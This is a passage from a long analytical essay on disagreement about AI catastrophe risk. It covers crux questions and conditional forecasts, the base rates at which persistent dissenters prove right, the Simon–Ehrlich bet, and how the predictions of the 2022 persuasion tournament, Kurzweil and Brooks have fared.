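The expected convergence also depends entirely on their disagreement about how likely the crux is. By the identity, Yael's two conditional forecasts average to her headline forecast when weighted by her own probability for the crux. With her 31.5%, the expected difference between their forecasts is 22.7 points, the same as now. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. In general, two people who agree on a crux's probability can't expect its answer to bring them closer on average, on either scale. A good shared crux is one that both sides would interpret the same way but that one side thinks is much more likely.

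Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a question whose answer would almost completely resolve a disagreement. One person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would move to 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, and learning whether it does would close over 99% of the gap between their forecasts.

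Some cruxes are likely to increase disagreement. One asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. A concerned participant called Riley would lower an estimate of 30% to 15% if so and raise it to about 34% if not. A skeptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so Riley's estimate will most likely rise while Claire's stays the same.

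### Why the views held

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence. The simplest is that the two sides had misunderstood each other. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side wrote for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as moderate evidence against a misunderstanding in one passage and as strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since it is easier to list an opponent's arguments than to see why they convince anyone, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them.

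In the 2022 tournament, the five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. This is slight evidence the other way, but five people are too few to show that understanding the other side brings opinions together.

The two sides expected different things by 2030 on some questions. The median concerned participant gave the METR crux 25%, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. The sides were close on other questions, such as whether AI would write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, at 65% and 70%. No single question explained more than 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

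Arithmetic partly explains why a forecaster with a very low headline number must expect most cruxes to leave it roughly unchanged. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Strong evidence could still move her, though. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the three abilities, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Two independent surprises of that size would take her to about 9%, and three to about 50%.

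The third explanation, that the dispute concerns events after 2030, has the most support. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. The concerned group's total of 40% was similar to the skeptics' 30%, but the two groups differed greatly on timing.

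| Period | Concerned group's median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. If the world reaches 2100 without any of the bad outcomes, the concerned group should then see less remaining risk than the skeptics, about 6% compared with about a third. These figures are rough because group medians don't have to add up to 100%, and the skeptics' medians do not.

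Seven years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence to settle such a dispute. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. Reaching 2030 without such a disaster is therefore 99.65% likely on one view and 99.99% likely on the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.003. Both groups could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still disagree almost as much in 2030 as they did in 2023.

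The last explanation is that the groups disagree about what counts as evidence. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought the fate of large animals when humans arrived was the better precedent. Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most valuable to the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. The most valuable to the concerned group was the question about the five safety researchers, which had no value for the median skeptic.

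Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected people they trust to change their minds only if something persuasive had happened, and weren't simply copying their peers. This is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can miss evidence that each member could have judged alone.

*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether they rest on definitions, facts, causes or moral views. A crux that resolves by 2030 can settle a disagreement about facts, and perhaps one about causes, but not one about definitions or moral views.

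The last two explanations lead to different predictions. If the dispute is about timing, the sides should converge once the decisive years arrive, but if it is about what counts as evidence, each may find a reason to keep its position. The study can't show which is right, and Rosenberg and colleagues also allow for motives unrelated to evidence.

### Holding a forecaster to her conditionals

A stated conditional forecast commits a person to an update of a particular size, and an observer can check whether the person makes it when the crux resolves. The concerned participant in the VOI example said that her forecast would fall from 25% to 6.2% if the crux occurred. If it occurs and she is still at 25% a month later, with no other news to offset it, then either she misjudged how she would react or she doesn't update on evidence that she called important.

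In the opposite case, a forecaster's conditional forecasts all equal her headline number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a skeptic called Eve, who put the probability of the catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a crux about AI-assisted cyberattacks and stayed at 3% if it occurred, so the crux had zero value of information for her. A person who answers every crux this way has said in advance that no event on the list would change her forecast, so an observer can't later accuse her of ignoring those events.

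For the median skeptic, 18 of the 37 cruxes had a VOI of zero or so close to zero that rounding could explain the difference. For the median concerned participant, seven did. A forecaster who gives many such answers isn't necessarily closed to evidence, because the list of cruxes may be poor. The next step is to ask her to name an event that would change her forecast. If she can't, she is a non-updater by her own account.

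For this purpose, the size of the stated jump matters more than the VOI. One crux described two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The median skeptic would raise her forecast to 1.3% if they happened, about 13 times her headline number, but the VOI is tiny because she gave them a 0.25% chance. An observer who thinks a crux is more likely than she does should expect to learn more from it than she does. Rosenberg and colleagues made this calculation for the METR crux by combining the skeptics' conditional forecasts with the concerned group's probabilities, and the median VOI to the skeptics rose about 120-fold.

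One of the cruxes now seems to have occurred. It was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and mathematicians got a proof of it with AI in November 2026. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers formally decides whether the crux has occurred.

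The median concerned participant had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if this happened and 23.75% if it didn't. The median skeptic had put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. A participant near either median whose estimate hasn't changed since the proof is doing almost exactly what they said they would do. One who has doubled their estimate because of the proof has learned that their earlier conditional forecasts were wrong.

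The skeptics had also given this crux a 20% probability, against the concerned group's 10%. A crux's outcome is evidence about the forecasters as well as the headline question, and this one favours the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of two. The METR crux would be much stronger evidence if it occurred, with a ratio of 25 in favour of the concerned group, but if it doesn't occur, the ratio is only 1.3 in favour of the skeptics.

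### Where conditional forecasts mislead

Many conditions never occur, so nobody can check the forecasts that depend on them. A skeptic can promise a large update on an event she considers almost impossible, because she doesn't expect to have to make it. If the event doesn't occur, her forecast should fall, but by too little to check. For example, someone at 0.1% who gives the METR crux a 1% chance, and would go to 1% if it occurred, is committed to 0.09% if it doesn't. The test therefore works best on cruxes that the forecaster herself thinks fairly likely.

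Conditional forecasts can reflect what an event would reveal about the world, though people also read them as claims about what it would cause. A forecaster may give a higher chance of catastrophe if the government passes strict AI laws, even if she thinks the laws useful, because she expects governments to pass them only if AI has already become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered this way, so the forecasts don't show which policies the participants think would reduce the risk.

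Participants disagreed about what explosive economic growth, defined in the study as world output rising at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070, would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no change. Vincent, a concerned participant, would go to 60%, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy is powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, another concerned participant, would fall to 1%. The question counted only output under human control, so she took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

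Forecasters may also imagine different events when they condition on a yes. Someone who thinks dangerous AI unlikely will imagine that METR's three abilities appeared in a weak form that barely met the definition, while someone who thinks it likely will imagine a model escaping its developers. Their conditional forecasts then differ even if they would react identically to the same event. A forecaster can also use the ambiguity as an excuse afterwards, saying that the event met the wording but wasn't what she had in mind. Narrower wording reduces this problem but can't remove it, as the Riemann example shows. That crux covered any solution by 2030, and one in 2026 may be stronger evidence of fast progress than one in 2029.

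People may not know how events will change their forecasts. Concerned participants mostly expected to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project largely because of growing attention to AI policy. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to rise to 37% after the two escalating disasters. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%, below the group's headline forecast, presumably because some had decided that a disaster would provoke a strong response. Since an hour of thought can reverse the direction of a stated update, observers shouldn't treat a quick answer as a firm commitment.

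Each group had 11 people, so chance also affects which cruxes look best. Rosenberg and colleagues redrew their samples at random many times and found that only a few questions kept a high rank. They also didn't ask how participants would react if several cruxes occurred together, which matters because the events are related. For example, if METR finds the three abilities, AI is probably also writing better AI.

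A separate Forecasting Research Institute project, called Conditional Trees, uses forecasts from AI experts to study combinations of events. In a conditional tree, each answer leads to further questions, so a forecaster says what she would believe after one event and then after a second. A full tree can require too many forecasts. With three yes-or-no questions it has eight endpoints, and with ten it has 1,024, so its designers have to choose the few branches that would tell them the most.

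## How often do persistent dissenters turn out to be right?

Conditional forecasts can take years to test, so an observer may want to know how often similar forecasters have been right, as a quicker guide. For persistent dissenters, people whose views stay far from most others' for years, this base rate has no single value. It depends on what counts as dissent, which cases the observer compares, and whether anyone recorded the dissenters who failed.

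A persistent dissenter's success rate mostly measures how often the majority is wrong. Suppose the average forecast of economic growth is unbiased, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a dissenter always forecasts one point more. He is on the right side of the average forecast in the 50% of years when growth beats it. His forecast is closer to the outcome only when growth beats the average forecast by more than half a point, which happens in 31% of years. He gets both rates without knowing anything about the economy. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always bets against a well-calibrated majority wins one time in ten when the majority is 90% confident and one time in three when it is 67% confident.

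Missing records of failed dissenters can greatly raise the apparent rate at which dissenters prove right. Suppose 50 people each reject the accepted answer to a different question, and five prove right. If later writers describe all five successes but only five of the 45 failures, their readers will think that dissenters are right half the time. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) describes the same error, in which someone who studies only successes can't see how many failures had the same feature.

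### People who call the extreme event

A survey that keeps everyone's forecasts avoids the problem of missing failures. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) examined three years of results from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, which asks for interest-rate and inflation forecasts. Forecasters who stayed close to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

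Denrell's example of a lucky winner is the economist Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data because he expected high inflation when most others didn't. Sohn credited a visit to a California clothing maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. Two laboratory experiments similarly found that people whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors, although others remembered them for the predictions they got right.

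NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are very rare, so a person who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one, while a person who overreacts to a single signal will do so often. Fang warns that prizes for the forecaster of the year could go to "a procession of cranks".

The survey evidence is thin, though. An unsigned post on the markets blog Daily Speculations points out that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and criticises the measure, which counted a call as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. People with more successful extreme calls tended to have larger average errors (a correlation of 0.53). The post argues that chance alone would produce such a link, since people who often stray far from the average will make large errors. This is a fair description of the result but only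 a partial objection to it, because Denrell and Fang's point is that hits accumulate with attempts, so a count of hits mostly shows how often someone tried. An observer with the full record can measure boldness directly instead of counting hits.

A correct crash prediction can be a bad sign about a forecaster's judgment. In a simple model, 100 of 1,000 forecasters are wild and predict a crash 30% of the time, whatever the evidence. The other 900 are careful and predict one 2% of the time. If a crash happens, 30 wild forecasters and 18 careful ones will have predicted it. Wild forecasters make up 62.5% of those who were right, but only 10% of the total.

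The answer changes if careful forecasters have some ability to predict crashes. If 10% of them predict a crash when one is coming, 90 of them get it right, and wild forecasters make up only 25% of everyone who does. The last column of the table shows who is right about two crashes, assuming each person's second prediction is independent of the first.

| Careful forecasters who call a real crash | People who called the first crash | Share of them who are wild | Share who are wild among those who called both crashes |
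|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 62.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 120 | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 300 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 570 | 5% | 3% |

If reckless forecasters predict a crash 30% of the time, whether or not one is coming, a correct call is evidence of recklessness whenever careful forecasters foresee fewer than 30% of crashes. A second correct call strengthens that evidence. When careful forecasters foresee more than 30%, each correct call is evidence of skill. Denrell told the Harvard Business Review that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", but this is true only when careful forecasters foresee exactly 30% of crashes. His stronger claim, that such predictions signal poor judgement, holds where extreme events are nearly unforeseeable, as may be the case with interest rates and inflation. Careful forecasters also missed much of the recent speed-up in AI, which suggests that many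 of the people who predicted it would have done so in any year.

The model also implies that an observer should count the share of a forecaster's predictions that come true. Suppose crashes come one year in 20. Over 20 years a wild forecaster predicts six, and 5% of such predictions come true. A careful forecaster who predicts 10% of real crashes and raises a false alarm in 1% of other years makes far fewer predictions, but about a third of them come true. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends checking how often predictions come true, as a calibration measure does, because grouping forecasts by outcome biases the result even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

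*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) measures how large this bias can be. In its simulation, a third of the variation in outcomes is predictable and the rest is chance. The best possible forecaster predicts exactly the predictable part. An extremist always adds 2.5 to that forecast, although outcomes have a standard deviation of only 1. Over all cases, the best forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the best forecaster misses by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16. The best forecaster looks worse there because chance caused most of each extreme outcome, so a forecast of only the predictable part was much too low.

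Lerch and colleagues note that if people examine forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

### Lasting optimists and pessimists

Economists who forecast growth every month make better subjects than people who call a crash once, because we can see whether they lean the same way for years. Batchelor (2007), in *Forecaster Behaviour and Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined forecasts by banks, companies and research institutes of growth and inflation in the G7 countries from 1991 to 2004. Each country had between 14 and 38 regular forecasters. In every country, some forecasters' year-ahead growth forecasts were reliably more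 optimistic than others' year after year, although the French result was borderline. In the US, forecasters kept their order even three months before the end of the year, when the remaining range was small.

The optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, because growth varied so much that the optimists came closer in some years and the pessimists in others. Batchelor found no detectable difference in accuracy between growth forecasters in any of the seven countries, though fourteen years of data are too few to reveal small differences. Inflation forecasters did differ clearly in accuracy in Britain and in the longer-range US forecasts. In a 1990 study of US forecasters, Batchelor and Dua also found persistent biases but little difference in accuracy.

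This finding is much more favorable to dissenters than Denrell and Fang's. One difference is how far the dissenters strayed from the average. A bank that is always slightly more pessimistic than its rivals loses hardly any accuracy when growth is hard to predict, whereas a forecaster who often differs from the average by more than 20% loses a lot. The survey may also be missing unsuccessful forecasters who dropped out, since Batchelor suggests that only those who balance accuracy against publicity well survive to become regular contributors.

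A persistent dissenter's record also depends on the country. The average forecast of US growth, made two years ahead, was almost exactly unbiased. The average forecast for Italy was 1.24 percentage points too high, and the first forecast exceeded the outcome in 11 of 15 years. A permanent pessimist would have been on the right side of the average about half the time in the US and about three quarters of the time in Italy, with no more insight in one country than in the other. Batchelor explains the bias by arguing that growth in Italy, Germany, France and Japan had slowed for good, and that sensible forecasters needed years to tell a lasting change from a run of bad luck. Persistent dissenters do best when a trend has changed and most forecasters are still learning about it.

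Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used the same survey for the US from 1991 to 2008, so their results overlap with Batchelor's. They sorted forecasters into thirds each year and calculated how often forecasters stayed in the same third the next year. By chance, 33% would stay.

| Forecasts made more than a year ahead | Stayed in the lowest third | Stayed in the highest third |
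|---|---|---|
| Growth | 58% | 66% |
| Inflation | 60% | 70% |

Only 7% of those who were most optimistic about growth were among the most pessimistic a year later.

Patton and Timmermann then asked why the leans last. They found that forecasters disagreed most about the distant future, with the spread of their growth forecasts falling from 0.42 points two years ahead to 0.07 one month ahead. If the disagreement came from seeing different news, it should have been smallest two years ahead, because this month's news has little bearing on growth that far off. Patton and Timmermann conclude that forecasters start from different priors, or different models, about what growth is normally like. They also found that disagreement grew in recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on those priors.

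Batchelor prefers a commercial explanation. A forecaster sells a number and can make it distinctive only by making it high or low, so a firm can build a reputation as the optimist or the pessimist. Someone who writes a book predicting economic collapse must stay gloomy for years to keep selling books and speeches. Laster, Bennett and Geoum offer a related theory in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Some customers know a forecaster's whole record, while others notice only who was most accurate last time, and forecasters who serve the second group gain by straying from the average. In twenty years of US data, how far forecasters strayed varied by industry, as the theory predicts. But Batchelor points out that the theory predicts exaggeration in both directions rather than a consistent lean in one direction.

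A forecaster may keep predicting low growth because she expects it or because the prediction attracts readers, and her forecasts would look the same either way. The two reasons can reinforce each other when someone who sincerely expects low growth finds readers who want to hear it. The difference matters to an observer because only a sincere forecast reflects the forecaster's judgement. Seeing whether she will bet on her published numbers would help to tell the two apart.

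### A wager on five metals

A famous bet between two people with fixed views began in 1980. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), believed that population growth would make resources scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon believed that higher prices would lead people to use less, find more and invent substitutes, making resources cheaper in the long run. Simon offered to let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year.

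Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. By 1990 the basket's inflation-adjusted price had fallen by 36%. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* recounts that the original basket had cost about $1,600 in 1990 dollars, and that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, the difference between that and the 1990 price.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (*Luck or skill?*, 2010) repeated the bet between Simon and Ehrlich for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets. The actual bet began in 1980 and covered one of his 15 worst decades, while 1998 to 2008 would have been his best. Many writers have nonetheless treated Simon's win as proof that he was right about scarcity.

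HumanProgress, which sides with Simon, replied by dividing each price by the hourly pay of American manual workers to get the hours of work needed to buy the basket. It also extended the data to 2019. It then dropped the years in which the US was at war, because the original contract would have cancelled the bet if the country was at war in September 1990.

| Ten-year bets | How the price is measured | Bets Simon would have won |
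|---|---|---|
| 99 bets, 1900 to 2008 | Adjusted for inflation | 38.4% |
| 110 bets, 1900 to 2019 | Hours of work | 54.2% |
| 73 bets, without the war years | Hours of work | 69.9% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Bets that start in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so a century of prices contains only about ten bets that don't overlap. Ten tosses of a fair coin often give six heads, so neither 38% nor 54% is good evidence that one man usually wins. The third figure also depends on excluding wars, when demand for metals tends to jump, but the contract's clause covered only the final weeks of the bet.

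Hours of work is the better measure of whether people can afford metals, and it clearly supports Simon over the whole period, since buying the basket took 87% fewer hours of work in 2019 than in 1900. But the bet Ehrlich lost covered only a decade. *Better lucky than good* treats Simon's side of the bet as a short sale, a trade that pays when a price falls, and judges the choice of metals, amounts and dates by what the two could have known at the time. This is the right way to judge a forecaster, because the price in 1990 was partly a matter of luck.

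Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a rematch, and the result would again have depended heavily on the choice of measure. According to an analysis quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Simon would have won on all the indicators he wanted, such as life expectancy and food supply, except the rate of skin cancer.

### Excuses for a miss

Most forecasts are easier to explain away than a lost bet. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 28,000 predictions about politics and economics that Tetlock collected from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance. Tetlock also compared how far they changed their minds after a miss with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists some of the defences they used instead of changing their minds: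 their forecast was only "off on timing", it had been a close call, or they had been unlucky.

Experts who say a failed forecast was wrong only about timing reduce how much they have to update. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of falling within five years, and the chance is 20% if the theory is false. If the government survives, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so her confidence in the theory should fall from 80% to 33%. If she now says the theory never implied more than a 50% chance within five years, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.8 and her confidence falls only to 71%. The excuse may be true, but she is entitled to the smaller update only if she said 50% at the start. If she can always add five more years, the theory can't be tested by any date.

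A forecaster can fairly argue that a failed forecast was nearly right if she also accepts that some of her successes nearly failed. Tetlock et al. (1998) found in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* that experts didn't do this. They readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this excused a failed forecast, but rejected the idea when it threatened their own account of the past. Experts with a strong preference for simple, settled answers did both more than others. Suppose one of them gets 16 of 40 forecasts right and counts eight near misses as hits. Her success rate rises from 40% to 60%. If she also counted as misses eight hits that came equally close to failing, it would stay at 40%.

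These habits lead non-updaters to sincerely believe they have good records. In a long review of futurists' predictions, the blogger Dan Luu found that those whose forecasts failed seldom examined their errors. They picked out a few successes and used them to promote their next predictions.

Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his checkable predictions right, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those with a score, got 10%. These scores depend heavily on who assigns them. Kurzweil's supporters have repeated a success rate of 86% for a list of his predictions, but Luu scored the same list at 7%. Futurists also make specific, exciting claims about distant dates, which are hard to get right. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every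 year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original estimate.

Luu then looked for people with better records, such as the economist Bryan Caplan, who had a perfect score, mostly from betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu chose these successful forecasters from memory, so the sample can't be used to estimate a base rate, and the comparison between the two groups is suggestive at best. Luu thought that the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything.

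### Wrong more often, and still useful

Even if dissenters are usually wrong, they may be worth including in a group's average. Suppose the true value is 100, and three people estimate 108, 110 and 112. A dissenter says 80, the worst estimate. The average of the first three is 110, and adding the dissenter brings it to 102.5, cutting the error from 10 to 2.5. Any estimate between 30 and 110 would have improved the average, so the dissenter could have been off by almost seven times the others' average error and still helped.

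A dissenter who is wrong can still make a group's average forecast more accurate if their error is in the opposite direction to everyone else's, and such differences are common. *Predicting Experimental Results* compared 208 academic experts who forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the experts. Laster and colleagues found that the average economic forecast outperformed almost every forecaster included in it, although many regularly deviated from it. An average can be more accurate than nearly all its members only if some of their errors cancel out.

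A dissenter who is consistently more optimistic or pessimistic than other forecasters is useful only when the others are biased in the opposite direction. The average two-year forecast of Italian growth was usually too high, so adding one more pessimist would have improved it in most years. The average US forecast had no consistent bias, so adding a pessimist with no new information would have made it slightly less accurate over time.

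## How have steadfast AI skeptics and AI boosters fared?

Some questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have resolved, and they show which way many forecasters leaned on AI. Well-known skeptics and boosters are harder to judge, because most gave dates without probabilities and some have graded their own predictions.

### The persuasion tournament three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International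 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the strength of the evidence is probably closer to the ratio for a single question, which ranges from 2.2 to 3.7.

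On climate questions, the experts' optimism about technology made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the pattern may mean only that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, though that optimism was closer to the truth in AI.

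Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

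The success of the no-change rule does not support people who never change their minds. The rule predicts that the latest figure will stay the same, so its forecast changes whenever the figure does. Suppose the best AI score on a test is 40% this year and 70% next year. The rule forecasts 40% the first time and 70% the second, while a skeptic who says 40% both times ends up 30 points below the rule's second forecast. The trend rule also applies a fixed method to new data, and it can forecast very rapid change.

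According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the three test scores, participants predicted too little progress, so the no-change rule, which predicts none, must have done worse.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks such as human extinction. A good short-run score therefore doesn't support either skepticism or worry about AI catastrophe. But with only 38 questions, a weak correlation could easily have gone undetected.

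Another group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he affirms it, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it is only about 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters. Skeptics earn very little credit each time they correctly predict that an unlikely event won't happen, so they need a long record to show better judgement.

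### Kurzweil's date

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and he still expects human-level AI by 2029. In June 2024 Gary Marcus interpreted an interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to about 2032. Marcus (2024) published a correction from Kurzweil, who had not revised or redefined his forecast. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 AI would be able to perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and had said only that matching the best human poets might take longer.

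Someone who believed that AI had the same chance of arriving every year would have needed a lot of encouraging news to keep Kurzweil's 2029 date from 1999 to 2024. If she gave a 50% chance by 2029 in 1999, the same model would give 11% in 2024, and returning to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8. Kurzweil instead projects exponential growth in computing and expects human-level AI once computers are powerful enough. Its absence before the late 2020s is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast, but a long slowdown in computing would be strong evidence against it.

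Kurzweil based his predictions on a "law of accelerating returns" that supposedly governs the evolution of both life and technology. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider the general law almost certainly wrong, since a meteor strike or a different political history could easily have shifted its dates. They find the narrower claim about growth in computing much stronger, because few plausible changes to recent history would have stopped that growth.

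Armstrong and colleagues also tested Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They split these into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who were told to count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 verdicts, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. Of the classified verdicts, 48% were "true" or "weakly true". They consider this impressive because many of the statements were specific.

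Kurzweil's own count was much higher. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counts 89 of his 108 predictions as "entirely correct" and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a success rate of 94%. A later count gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%, which Luu's much stricter reading cut to 7%.

Most of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads each statement. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. He defended this by saying many or most chips already used vertical stacking, but IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey that expected such chips to have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. He also argued that his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses was right because some existed. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally,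 this was false, and if it only meant that small devices would spread, many were already on sale.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made 20 years ahead, came true much less often than his ten-year predictions, about half of which were right. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements from the same book, and more than half of their verdicts were "false". They unanimously rejected five, including one that phone calls would routinely carry high-resolution three-dimensional images. His forecast for 2029 was made 30 years ahead. That date becomes 2039 if his predictions come true about ten years late, or 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects.

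Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999. A forecaster with real insight at the time might have had a 20% chance of naming a year within two years of the right one, compared with about 5% for someone who picked a year at random from the 21st century. Kurzweil's correct prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 20% probability that he had such insight to 50%. The evidence would be weaker if people had singled him out afterwards because his date happened to be right.

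If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would also be little evidence that his reasons were right. IEEE Spectrum reports that he expected researchers to reach human-level AI after reverse-engineering the human brain, but language models have advanced by a different route. Since his self-assessment suggests that he makes poor use of feedback, Armstrong and colleagues recommend giving more weight to his model than to his judgement. A correct prediction would mostly support the idea that growth in computing is a good guide to when AI arrives.

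Kurzweil's forecast would still compare well with others if it narrowly missed. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, he will have been off by four years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* drew estimates from the 2022 tournament that would be off by 13 years for experts and 27 for superforecasters, even though they were made 23 years after his forecast.

### Brooks's predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. It covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He predicted that events would happen "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

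In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. He retired the long tables in mid-2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he rules on seven more dates, all from 2026 to 2028, before they arrived. The table counts an event with both an earliest and a latest date as two predictions.

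| Field | Predictions | Already ruled on | Ruled on early in mid-2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving, electric and flying cars | 19 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Robotics and AI | 20 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| Human spaceflight | 14 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 53 | 34 | 7 | 19 |

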